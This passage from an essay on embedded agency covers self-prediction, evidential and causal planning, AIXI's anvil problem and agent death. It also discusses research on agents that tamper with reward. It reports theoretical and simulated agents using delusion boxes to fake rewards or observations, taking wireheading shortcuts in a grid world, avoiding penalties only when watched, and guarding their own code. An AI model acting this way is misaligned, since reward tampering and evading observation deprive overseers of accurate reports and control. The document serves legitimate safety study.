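One remedy is to make the robot occasionally try each action at random. If a sound robot goes right once in a thousand runs, a turn to the right is nearly always an experiment, and the estimate for the right path rises to about 9.99. The robot mustn't be able to predict when it will experiment, or it could treat the experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

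Even then, an experiment shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Suppose an agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals once at random, it might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen the theft. But if it learned from this to steal as a policy, the interviewer would see that in the source code and wouldn't hire it.

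### May a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

Some philosophers would avoid the problem by denying that an agent can have probabilities for the actions it is choosing between. *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) quotes Wolfgang Spohn's principle that an adequate decision model "must not explicitly or implicitly contain any subjective probabilities for acts". Isaac Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. As Wyeth remarks, AIXI fits the slogan because it plans its decisions and doesn't predict them.

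One argument for the principle is about betting. On a common view, your probability for rain is the price at which you would buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A ticket could also pay a dollar if you press the button. If you don't otherwise care about the button, you will pay 99 cents for the ticket and then press. If leaving the button alone is worth five dollars to you, you won't pay a cent. The price depends on how the prize compares with your other reasons, so it doesn't measure how likely you thought you were to press before anyone offered you the ticket.

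James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have all defended self-prediction against arguments of this kind. The natural reply to this one is that offering someone a bet on their own act disturbs the probability the bet is supposed to measure. Bets are therefore a poor way to find out people's probabilities for their own acts, but people may still have them. The reply seems right for the robots discussed here, because their self-models come from a record of past actions, and nobody has to offer them a bet to find out what those models predict.

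Another argument is that the probabilities an agent gives to its own acts would be useless. In Leonard Savage's decision theory, an agent ranks its acts using the probabilities of the possible circumstances and the utilities of the outcomes, without using the probabilities of the acts themselves. This is a good argument when the circumstances are unrelated to the choice, but sometimes they are related. In one puzzle, a man in Damascus learns that Death will be waiting for him tomorrow in whichever city Death has predicted he will choose, Damascus or Aleppo. The probability he gives to going to Aleppo is relevant to his decision, because the higher it is, the more reason he has to stay in Damascus.

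Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation of this sort as a process that feeds on the agent's own predictions, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) gives his rule for two acts:

$$\frac{dP(A_2)}{dt}\propto EU(A_2)-EU(A_1)$$

The agent becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently has the higher expected utility $EU$. That shift is new evidence about the circumstances, so the agent recalculates, and continues until it is certain of one act or its inclination stops changing. Suppose Death's predictions are perfect, and the man gives probability $p$ to going to Aleppo. If he treats Death's location as already settled, his chance of surviving is $1-p$ in Aleppo and $p$ in Damascus. So $p$ rises when it is below 1/2, falls when it is above, and comes to rest at 1/2. His probability for his own act affects every step of this deliberation. (*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* acknowledges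 that one may deny that deliberating produces such evidence.)

Levi also worried that foreseeing a choice would eliminate it. If an agent is certain that it will choose rationally and has worked out that pressing the button is best, it must be certain that it will press. Not pressing is then no longer a possibility, so the agent has nothing left to decide. This is the philosophical version of the division by zero. Joyce replies that a belief about one's own choice is unlike other beliefs because the agent can make it true or false by deciding. Levi's argument also requires certainty, since an agent that is 99% sure it will press still has another option.

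Agents such as Self-AIXI also assign probabilities to their next action and then choose it without contradiction. A follower of Levi could say that these numbers aren't beliefs if the agent ignores them when it chooses, and some of these agents do ignore them. But an agent that evaluates an action by conditioning on it must use act probabilities at least implicitly, because it has to calculate how likely each of its hypotheses made the action. Spohn's principle forbids this kind of implicit use. If Levi and Spohn are right, then, their objection applies to planning by conditioning, but not to planning in general.

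### The embedded best response

Meulemans and colleagues avoid the division by zero by requiring the agent's beliefs to have a grain of uncertainty. Their agent predicts actions and percepts with one mixture $\rho$ over universes. The mixture has a grain of uncertainty if it gives a positive probability to every finite history and to every action that might come next. This condition is easy to meet, since it is enough to include one universe where everything happens at random. The agent only has to regard every action as possible, whereas forced exploration required it to try every action.

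The agent can now evaluate any policy $\pi$. It replaces its self-model with $\pi$ and keeps its predictions of percepts:

$$\rho^\pi(h_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})\,\rho(s_i\mid h_{<i}a_i),\qquad \pi_{\text{EBR}}\in\arg\max_\pi V_{\rho^\pi}(h)\ \text{ for every history } h$$

The embedded best response policy, $\pi_{\text{EBR}}$, doesn't depend on how likely the agent thought each action was overall. But universes that made the action likely still gain weight, because $\rho(s_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)$ is conditional on the action.

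Wyeth's agent in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* also conditions on its actions, but it chooses only the next one and uses its self-model to predict the rest. Wyeth considers the case where this agent reads its own source code and presumably becomes certain, or nearly certain, of its future decisions. Conditioning never requires the agent to divide by zero, because its mixture, which uses a reflective oracle, gives every finite history a positive probability. He leaves open what happens when learning drives the probability of an action very close to zero.

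A small example suggests that the robot could choose badly if it conditions on its own action. Suppose it assigns 99.9% probability to a universe in which it never presses the button. In that universe, the lamp is on 60% of the time when the robot leaves the button alone, and a press would light it for certain. The remaining 0.1% goes to a universe in which the robot's presses and the lamp are all coin tosses. The robot wants the lamp on at the next step. Conditioning on a press eliminates the first universe, because the robot never presses there, and leaves only the coin tosses, so pressing has a value of 0.5. Leaving the button alone has a value of about 0.6, so the robot leaves it alone, even though it was almost certain that a press would light the lamp.

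### Conditioning and intervening

The alternative is to treat the action as an intervention, as if someone had reached in from outside and set it. Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter extended both approaches to sequences of decisions in 2015, and Meulemans and colleagues take the contrast from them. With $w$ for the weights of the universes $\lambda$, the two predictions are

$$\text{conditioning:}\quad \rho(s_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\lambda(s_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

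$$\text{intervening:}\quad \rho(s_t\mid h_{<t},\mathrm{do}(a_t))=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h_{<t})\,\lambda(s_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

The two formulas differ only in their weights. An agent that conditions also updates its beliefs about which universe it is in on its own action, while an agent that intervenes updates them only on percepts, so the weights in the second formula depend only on past percepts. Planning by conditioning is called evidential decision theory, and planning by intervening, causal decision theory.

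In the lamp example, intervening gives the sensible answer. The first universe keeps its 99.9% probability, so pressing has a value of $0.999\times1+0.001\times0.5=0.9995$, and the robot presses. This requires the first universe to specify what the lamp would do after a press that never happens there. A universe that is only a program that prints out a history doesn't contain that information. Someone has to divide it into a policy and an environment that responds to any action, and then every hypothesis again treats the agent as separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar observation about decision problems in general. We can easily see from outside which choice is correct, because we can imagine putting different agents into the problem, but by then we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the difficulty.

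### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The two methods disagree most clearly when an agent plays against a copy of itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents that run the same program each decide once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the copying is imperfect, so that whatever one agent does, its twin does the same with probability 0.9.

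An agent that conditions on its action expects

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.9\times3+0.1\times0=2.7,\qquad \text{defect: } 0.9\times1+0.1\times5=1.4$$

and so it cooperates. An agent that intervenes uses one probability $q$ that the twin cooperates, and this probability is the same whichever action it considers:

$$\text{cooperate: } 3q,\qquad \text{defect: } 5q+(1-q)=1+4q$$

Defecting is better by $1+q$ points, whatever $q$ is.

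The two agents can agree on every fact. Suppose both give probability 0.8 to having an exact copy as a twin, which is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, and 0.2 to having a twin that tosses its own coin. This gives the 0.9, since $0.8+0.2\times\frac12=0.9$. The causal agent accepts that the twins will probably match, but it hasn't acted yet, so it puts $q$ at 1/2 and expects 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Two causal agents therefore defect and get 1 point each, while two evidential agents cooperate and get 3 each.

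If the twins choose the same action with probability $m$, cooperating has an expected payoff of $3m$ and defecting has one of $5-4m$, so the evidential agent cooperates only when $m$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Joint AIXI is an evidential planner, but Wyeth and Hutter call its rule "somewhat short-sighted" because the agent predicts the next percept without conditioning on the later actions it intends to take. In a two-round game, for example, a firm intention to cooperate in the second round would be evidence about what the twin is doing in the first, but Joint AIXI doesn't use it.

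### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, each player's policy is a best reply to the other players' policies, held fixed. Cooperation between twins can't be a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, because a player who treats the twin's choice as fixed does better by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define new equilibria for agents that condition on their own actions, drawing partly on Spohn's later work on "dependency equilibria", in which players' choices may depend on each other.

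In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Requiring correct predictions brings back the division by zero. If both twins always cooperate and each correctly predicts this, each assigns probability zero to defecting, so the value of defecting is undefined.

Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap by taking a limit. The agent first believes that both twins cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. For any positive $\varepsilon$, the agent is certain that its twin will make the same choice it does, so it values defecting at 1 point and cooperating at 3. The agent keeps these values as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

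Whether cooperation is a best response depends on the choice of limit. Suppose the agent had instead given the probability $\varepsilon$ to the case in which it defects and its twin cooperates. Its final beliefs about what will happen would be the same, but defecting would be worth 5 points, so cooperation would no longer be a best response. The agent can't learn from observation which limit is right, because it and its twin always cooperate.

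An embedded equilibrium replaces each agent's private limit with a public one. All the agents know the same probability distribution over the universes that are possible given how the agents are related. They may be genetic kin, for example, or a designer may have made them identical. When an agent considers an action it never takes, it consults this distribution. Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is an embedded equilibrium for a suitable distribution, but some embedded equilibria, such as cooperation between twins, are not Nash equilibria.

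Agents can also learn to cooperate. In one of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Neither agent knows that the other is its copy. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to this, and otherwise expects an opponent drawn independently from the same prior over policies. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates when it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy.

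Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy drawn from that prior defects $k$ times in a row against a defector. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.2$, and $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability of a copy starts at 20% and rises to 33%, 45% and then 56%, so the agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from then on. But if policies that always defect against a defector have at least a quarter of the prior weight, the probability never gets above 50%, and the agents defect forever.

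Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents in a repeated game eventually come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if they have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. If they also share a mixture, their behaviour comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. Outside repeated games with known rewards, subjective embedded equilibrium rules out very little, since suitable beliefs about untried actions can make any combination of deterministic policies such an equilibrium.

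Meulemans and colleagues show that a separated agent also learns to cooperate if its hypotheses include, with the same $\alpha$, an environment that copies its action. It then falsely believes that its own cooperation causes the other player's, but it never sees anything to contradict this. They claim that the embedded agent has a better reason for its starting beliefs, since a universe with two identical agents is simple to describe, while a copying environment looks like an ad hoc addition.

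### Is one's own act evidence?

Newcomb's problem is the clearest case against the evidential planner. An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1,000,000 if you were predicted to take only that box, and nothing if you were predicted to take both. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, conditioning on your choice gives an expected $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. But the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both gets you $1,000 more in either case. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) cites David Lewis's statement of the causal view. On this view, you should value an act using your unconditional beliefs about how outcomes depend on acts, because a prediction can depend on your choice statistically without depending on it causally.

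Ordinary cases can make the evidential planner look worse. The robot that doesn't call for repairs, because robots that call tend to be broken, avoids bad news but stays broken. Defenders of evidential planning answer with the tickle defence. If the robot can already sense its own condition, or its inclination to call, then the call is no further evidence of damage, and the robot can make it.

The defence may also remove the reason to cooperate with a twin. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* describes a version in which the probabilities conditional on each act move closer together as the agent deliberates. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the chance that the twin cooperates starts at 0.9 if the agent cooperates and 0.1 if it defects. Once deliberation has brought these to 0.7 and 0.3, cooperating is worth 2.1 points and defecting 2.2, so the evidential agent defects as well. Whether deliberation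 gets that far depends on how fast the probabilities converge and when the agent stops deliberating. In that paper's treatment of Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent who starts undecided ends up most likely to take one box, but may still take both.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that the causal method is right for an agent that is separate from the system it models, because its action then comes from outside that system. An embedded agent's decision is part of how its universe unfolds. If the agent treats its decision as an outside intervention, it discards information about agents like itself and predicts them less well. Meulemans and colleagues also favor conditioning on practical grounds, because today's large predictive models don't easily allow interventions.

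This is a good argument about prediction, but it is less conclusive about choice. An agent that compares several actions has to evaluate some that it will never take, and the actual history of the universe contains no facts about those. In the lamp example, conditioning on such an action made the robot discard nearly everything it knew about the lamp.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed describes a case in which the causal planner seems to do worse. You must choose between two bets on the proposition that earlier events have already determined that you will take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Whatever the past was like, Bet 1 leaves you $9 better off than Bet 2 would, so Ahmed holds that any genuine causal theory recommends it. But in a deterministic world, everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and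 everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. *ecl potential objections and faq*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a doubt about whether a causal planner would take Bet 1, since taking Bet 2 "causes" the proposition to be true. The causal planner would then avoid the loss, but only by treating the past as something a present choice can affect, which would remove most of its reason for taking both boxes.

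An agent might not have to choose in advance between causal and evidential prediction. Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that gives some weight to both, although it judges them by the causal standard. It turns every universe into an environment before averaging, and updates each environment's weight only on how well that environment predicted the percepts. They mention the mixture only as an aside and don't study how an agent that used it would behave.

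Both methods do badly on some problems. In a game from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice gets a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she sees a low card, showing it brings her loss to zero, so both kinds of planner show it. But Bob understands how Alice reasons, so when she hides her card he knows it is high, and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is 50 cents, whereas if she never showed her card, Bob would always say 1/2 and she would lose only 25 cents.

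To get the better result, Alice has to choose a whole pattern of responses as if she hadn't yet seen the card, which updateless decision theory recommends. Demski and Garrabrant find the theory elegant but doubt that an embedded agent could follow it in full. It requires an earlier self that could foresee every situation, but an agent smaller than its world will meet possibilities it never considered.

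## Learning that the world can destroy or rewrite the agent

All these ways of choosing an action assume that the agent will still be there to act at the next step, which a physical robot can't count on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happened, because it can't represent an outside event that changes how it computes. This is called the anvil problem.

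The problem arises because the perception-action loop assumes that the agent is always present at the next step and that the environment can affect the agent's memory only through the sensor. AIXI's planning equation has a maximum at every future step, and each maximum represents a choice that AIXI will make with a complete memory of what it has seen. AIXI may therefore predict exactly how an anvil would crush the computer it runs on, and still calculate the best action to take afterwards.

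Bensinger develops the objection in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. He finds it hard to say what AIXI would expect after the blow. It might expect to keep seeing the lab, or to see it better without a gritty camera lens in the way. Pointing a scanner at AIXI's memory chips wouldn't help, because AIXI could predict every reading and still calculate its future actions from an undamaged memory.

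This shows only that the theory doesn't rule out AIXI dropping the anvil, not that AIXI would drop it. People haven't experienced their own deaths either, but Bensinger argues that a person can watch others die or suffer brain damage and draw conclusions about himself, because he takes himself to be the same kind of thing. AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI itself, so it has no reason to think that any brain it observes works like its own.

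Xia suggests that the programmers train AIXI to avoid danger by lowering its reward a little whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to avoid only the dangers its programmers recognise. It might also notice that the penalties come when a hand is near the punishment button, and go back to the cliff when nobody is watching. And if it suspects there is a large reward at the bottom, a few small penalties won't stop it from jumping to find out.

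### When the history stops

AIXI does have one way to represent its end. Its hypotheses are semimeasures, whose probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies:

$$L_\mu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{s_t}\mu(s_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

An agent needs a new percept to choose its next action, so if no percept comes, it does nothing more. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this exactly like entering a permanent state with reward 0. The 0 follows from the definition of value, a sum that has no terms after the percepts stop.

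The agent's attitude to death therefore depends on whether its other rewards are above or below zero. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* has an example with two buttons. The safe button gives a reward of 1. The risky button gives 2, but half the time the history ends before the reward arrives. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always pressing the safe button is worth 1, and always pressing the risky one is worth

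$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23$$

Now add a third button that ends the history at once, and subtract 3 from every reward. In an environment that never ends, the subtraction would make no difference to which policy is best. Here it reverses the order:

| Policy | Death, rewards 1 and 2 | Death, rewards −2 and −1 | Ignorance, rewards 1 and 2 | Ignorance, rewards −2 and −1 |
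|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | −1/3 | 4/3 | −5/3 |
| End at once | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Ending is the worst option in the first column and the best in the second. Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

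The last two columns follow the other interpretation, in which the missing probability is ignorance about how the history continues. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proposes valuing each policy by its worst continuation. With rewards of 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The risky policy then gets at least 1 per step, plus an extra 1 for each step the history survives, so its value is 4/3.

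Subtracting 3 no longer changes the order. But if the missing probability is a chance of death, this agent wrongly treats death as no worse than a life with the lowest possible reward. When that reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same values. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they don't think ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst. Their generalised AIXI can also assign a utility directly to each history that ends, so a designer could make death as bad as desired.

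### What survival teaches

Being able to represent death is not the same as expecting it at the right moment. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two worlds that look alike, except that one of them ends the history with probability 0.1 at every step. If the agent is still running after 20 steps, the dangerous world has a probability of only

$$\frac{0.9^{20}}{0.9^{20}+1}\approx 11\%$$

The arithmetic is correct, because if many robots start, half in each kind of world, about 11% of those still running after 20 steps are in the dangerous one. But the robots in the dangerous world grow surer that their world is safe, and they will never receive the evidence that would correct them. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of dying on the path it actually follows shrinks to zero as it survives, however dangerous the path is.

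The result doesn't extend to actions that AIXI avoids. If it never jumps off the cliff, the hypotheses "the jump is fatal" and "the jump is harmless" predict the same percepts, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. AIXI's beliefs about an untried anvil therefore depend heavily on its prior.

Bensinger thinks AIXI's prior wrongly favors programs that continue after the anvil lands. A program that prints everything AIXI has seen and then halts when the anvil lands needs an extra rule that AIXI has never seen in use. If that rule takes ten bits, the program starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that simply continues. Xia answers that an endless run of zeros would work as well as a halt, and that AIXI is good at predicting such sequences. Bensinger replies that every run of zeros AIXI has seen has eventually ended.

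Xia's answer seems better than Bensinger allows, at least for an AIXI that has learned some physics. A program that simulates the room and outputs the signal on the camera cable needs no extra rule to print blanks forever once the anvil has cut the cable. Another program might output the view from the camera's position whether or not a camera is there. The two programs make the same predictions until something happens to the cable, but a technician can refute the second program by briefly unplugging it. So AIXI could learn from a harmless experiment that its percepts depend on hardware.

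### Tampering with the actions

AIXI has more difficulty learning the same lesson about its actions. Suppose a technician attaches a probe to the robot's processor. The probe reverses each signal the processor sends, and the lamp follows the reversed signal. The robot's calculations select press, leave, press, but the signals that go out are leave, press, leave, so the lamp is off, on, off. If AIXI's history contains the signals that went out, then in that history the lamp followed the button all three times. AIXI takes past actions as given, even those it would never have chosen, so it learns nothing about the probe.

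Wyeth has proposed changing the agent so that, before each choice, it ignores its record of past actions and works out from its percepts alone what it would have chosen at every earlier step. Its history now contains press, leave, press, with the lamp off, on, off. This perfectly fits the hypothesis that, while the probe is attached, the lamp does the opposite of what the agent chooses.

Let $f$ be a rule that corrupts actions, $\pi_{\text{off}}$ the modified agent, and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ the same agent with its actions corrupted. Let $\mu_f$ be an environment that accepts an action, corrupts it by the same rule, and then behaves like $\mu$. Wyeth proves that

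$$V_\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\text{AIXI}}$$

The modified agent does as well under tampering as ordinary AIXI would if the tampering were openly part of its environment. If a program can compute the corruption, $\mu_f$ is the kind of environment AIXI can learn about. After enough harmless tampering, the simplest explanation is that physical events in the processor can break the link between choice and movement. Under that explanation, an anvil could break the link permanently, and the agent might never receive reward again.

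(Hutter had always denied that AIXI would drop the anvil. He and Wyeth eventually found that they had been making different assumptions about how AIXI acts after moves it would not have made.)

The theorem covers the tampering, but the argument extending it to the anvil is informal and relies on engineers to provide the harmless lessons first. The agent also needs an accurate record of its percepts, so the method would fail if a magnet erased the disk. A real robot can only approximate the ideal choice. If it later gets a faster processor, it may disagree with its own earlier choices and mistake them for tampering. Wyeth could not rule this out. Even in the ideal case, the agent comes to believe only that events in its processor can override its choices, not that the processor produces them.

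### Altered and still running

An agent makes no more decisions once its history stops, but a robot with falsified sensor readings or a rewritten program goes on acting, so missing probability can't represent what has happened to it. Ring and Orseau examined both kinds of alteration in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), a year before they described space-time embedded intelligence.

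A delusion box is a hypothetical device that sits between the environment and the agent. The agent can program it to replace any observation with another. Of four agents modelled on AIXI but given different aims, three would use the box to give themselves false observations.

The reinforcement learner uses the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it starts using the box no later than when the probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds for an average reward of 0.5. The goal-seeking agent starts at a much lower probability. Its goal is defined by observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If the real goal takes ten steps and three false observations would satisfy the definition, it uses the box once it gives the box a probability above $2^{3-10}$, which is less than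 1%. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent keeps exploring the world, since observations that it has programmed itself can't rule out any hypotheses about what lies beyond the box.

Ring and Orseau then move the agent's code into the environment, which can read and rewrite it, while a separate, infinitely fast device still runs it (their later work started from the same arrangement). When the agent plans, it evaluates each future using the action that its program at that point would choose:

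$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o,c}\rho(o,c\mid h,a)\,\big[w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\big]$$

Here $c$ is the program that the environment returns, and $h'$ is the history extended by the action $a$, the observation $o$ and $c$. The agent's beliefs are given by $\rho$, $u$ is the utility and $w$ is its weight. The term $c(h')$, the action that program $c$ takes after history $h'$, replaces the maximum in AIXI's equation. If the agent expects that pressing a button will turn it into a program that always turns left, it values pressing the button by the outcomes it expects from always turning left.

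So a Bayesian agent can represent being rewritten if its hypotheses predict its code along with its other percepts. The same rules no longer have to choose every action, as they did in the loop. But nothing can damage the device that runs the code, and even a rewritten program receives the complete, true history as its input.

For comparison, Ring and Orseau add a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code.

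| Agent | With the delusion box | When the environment can also rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | sets its own reward to 1 | can behave exactly like the survival agent |
| Goal-seeking | fakes the observations that define its goal | may look for safety first and then use the box |
| Prediction-seeking | makes its inputs predictable | tries to survive, but blinds itself to danger |
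| Knowledge-seeking | doesn't use it consistently | keeps investigating, but more cautiously |
| Survival | usually avoids it | stops exploring in some environments |

The result for the reinforcement learner comes from a special case. The only program that can replace it always takes the same action and sets the box to give no reward. With its original code, the agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. It can also fake the reward while leaving its other observations unchanged, so it can still watch for threats. The prediction-seeking agent, however, can't learn about a threat without making some prediction errors.

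Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but don't prove them as theorems, and the reinforcement learner's equivalence with the survival agent assumes that the learner already knows its environment. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That follows only if the aim is an agent that doesn't deceive itself, since wanting knowledge doesn't make an agent want anything else its designers value.

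### Simulated shortcuts

Researchers call this kind of self-deception wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) uses causal diagrams to examine which parts an agent has a reason to tamper with when it is partly inside its environment. If the true state of the world determines the reward, the agent gains by changing the reward signal or the function that computes it, but not by changing its observations. If the reward depends on observations, a cleaning robot can also gain by making a dirty floor look clean.

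If the reward depends on the robot's beliefs instead, closing its eyes doesn't help, but the robot then has a reason to edit the memory that holds those beliefs or the routine that updates them.

Majha and colleagues tested four of these six kinds of tampering in *AIXIjs* (2017), a program that runs small approximations of AIXI in a web browser. The agent moves around a square grid of between 7 and 20 tiles a side. It loses a little reward for moving and more for hitting walls, and gains reward at a dispenser that it has to find. One blue tile offers a shortcut:

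| What the blue tile changes | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | every reward becomes about $10^{16}$ |
| Reward function | every state gives the maximum reward |
| Observations | it sees itself surrounded by dispensers |
| Observation function | every tile looks like a dispenser |

The first version was already part of *AIXIjs*, and Majha and colleagues added the other three. The agents took the shortcut in all four, as expected from the diagrams. They sometimes missed it when they had little computing power, but took it consistently when they planned far enough ahead. The paper gives no success rates and does not simulate tampering with beliefs.

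These runs are weak evidence about embedded agents. The blue tile never modifies the program that plans and learns, so to the agent it is part of an ordinary environment that yields unusually high reward. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* classifies tampering with the reward function or the reward signal as a problem of embeddedness, and tampering with the function's inputs as a problem for any agent that sees only part of its world, embedded or not. By that classification, only the first two tiles test anything specific to embedded agents.

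### Why a Bayesian agent runs the experiment

Later work has mostly studied how a learner comes to want the shortcut. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent can never tell from its observations whether a reward is a message about the world or is itself what matters. Changing what the agent values doesn't necessarily help. Bill Hibbard had proposed defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its percepts, but *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that some utility functions of this kind directly favour self-delusion.

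*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) points out that a purely Bayesian agent has a reason to try wireheading just to see whether it works. Suppose a robot has 100 steps left and earns 0.8 per step for honest work. It gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard. If so, typing the number itself would earn 1 per step, and if not, the attempt would earn nothing for one step and have no other consequences. Honest work throughout is worth 80. One attempt, followed by whichever strategy turns out to be better, is worth

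$$0.1\times100+0.9\times(99\times0.8)=81.28$$

so the robot tries the keyboard. Bensinger's AIXI jumps off the cliff for the same reason.

The paper's alternative is an agent that judges each plan by how it does under the worst of the world-models the agent considers plausible enough. In the worst case the attempt leaves the robot with 79.2, so it keeps working. The same rule would stop it from dropping an anvil on its computer, provided that one of those plausible models predicts that the anvil would end its rewards.
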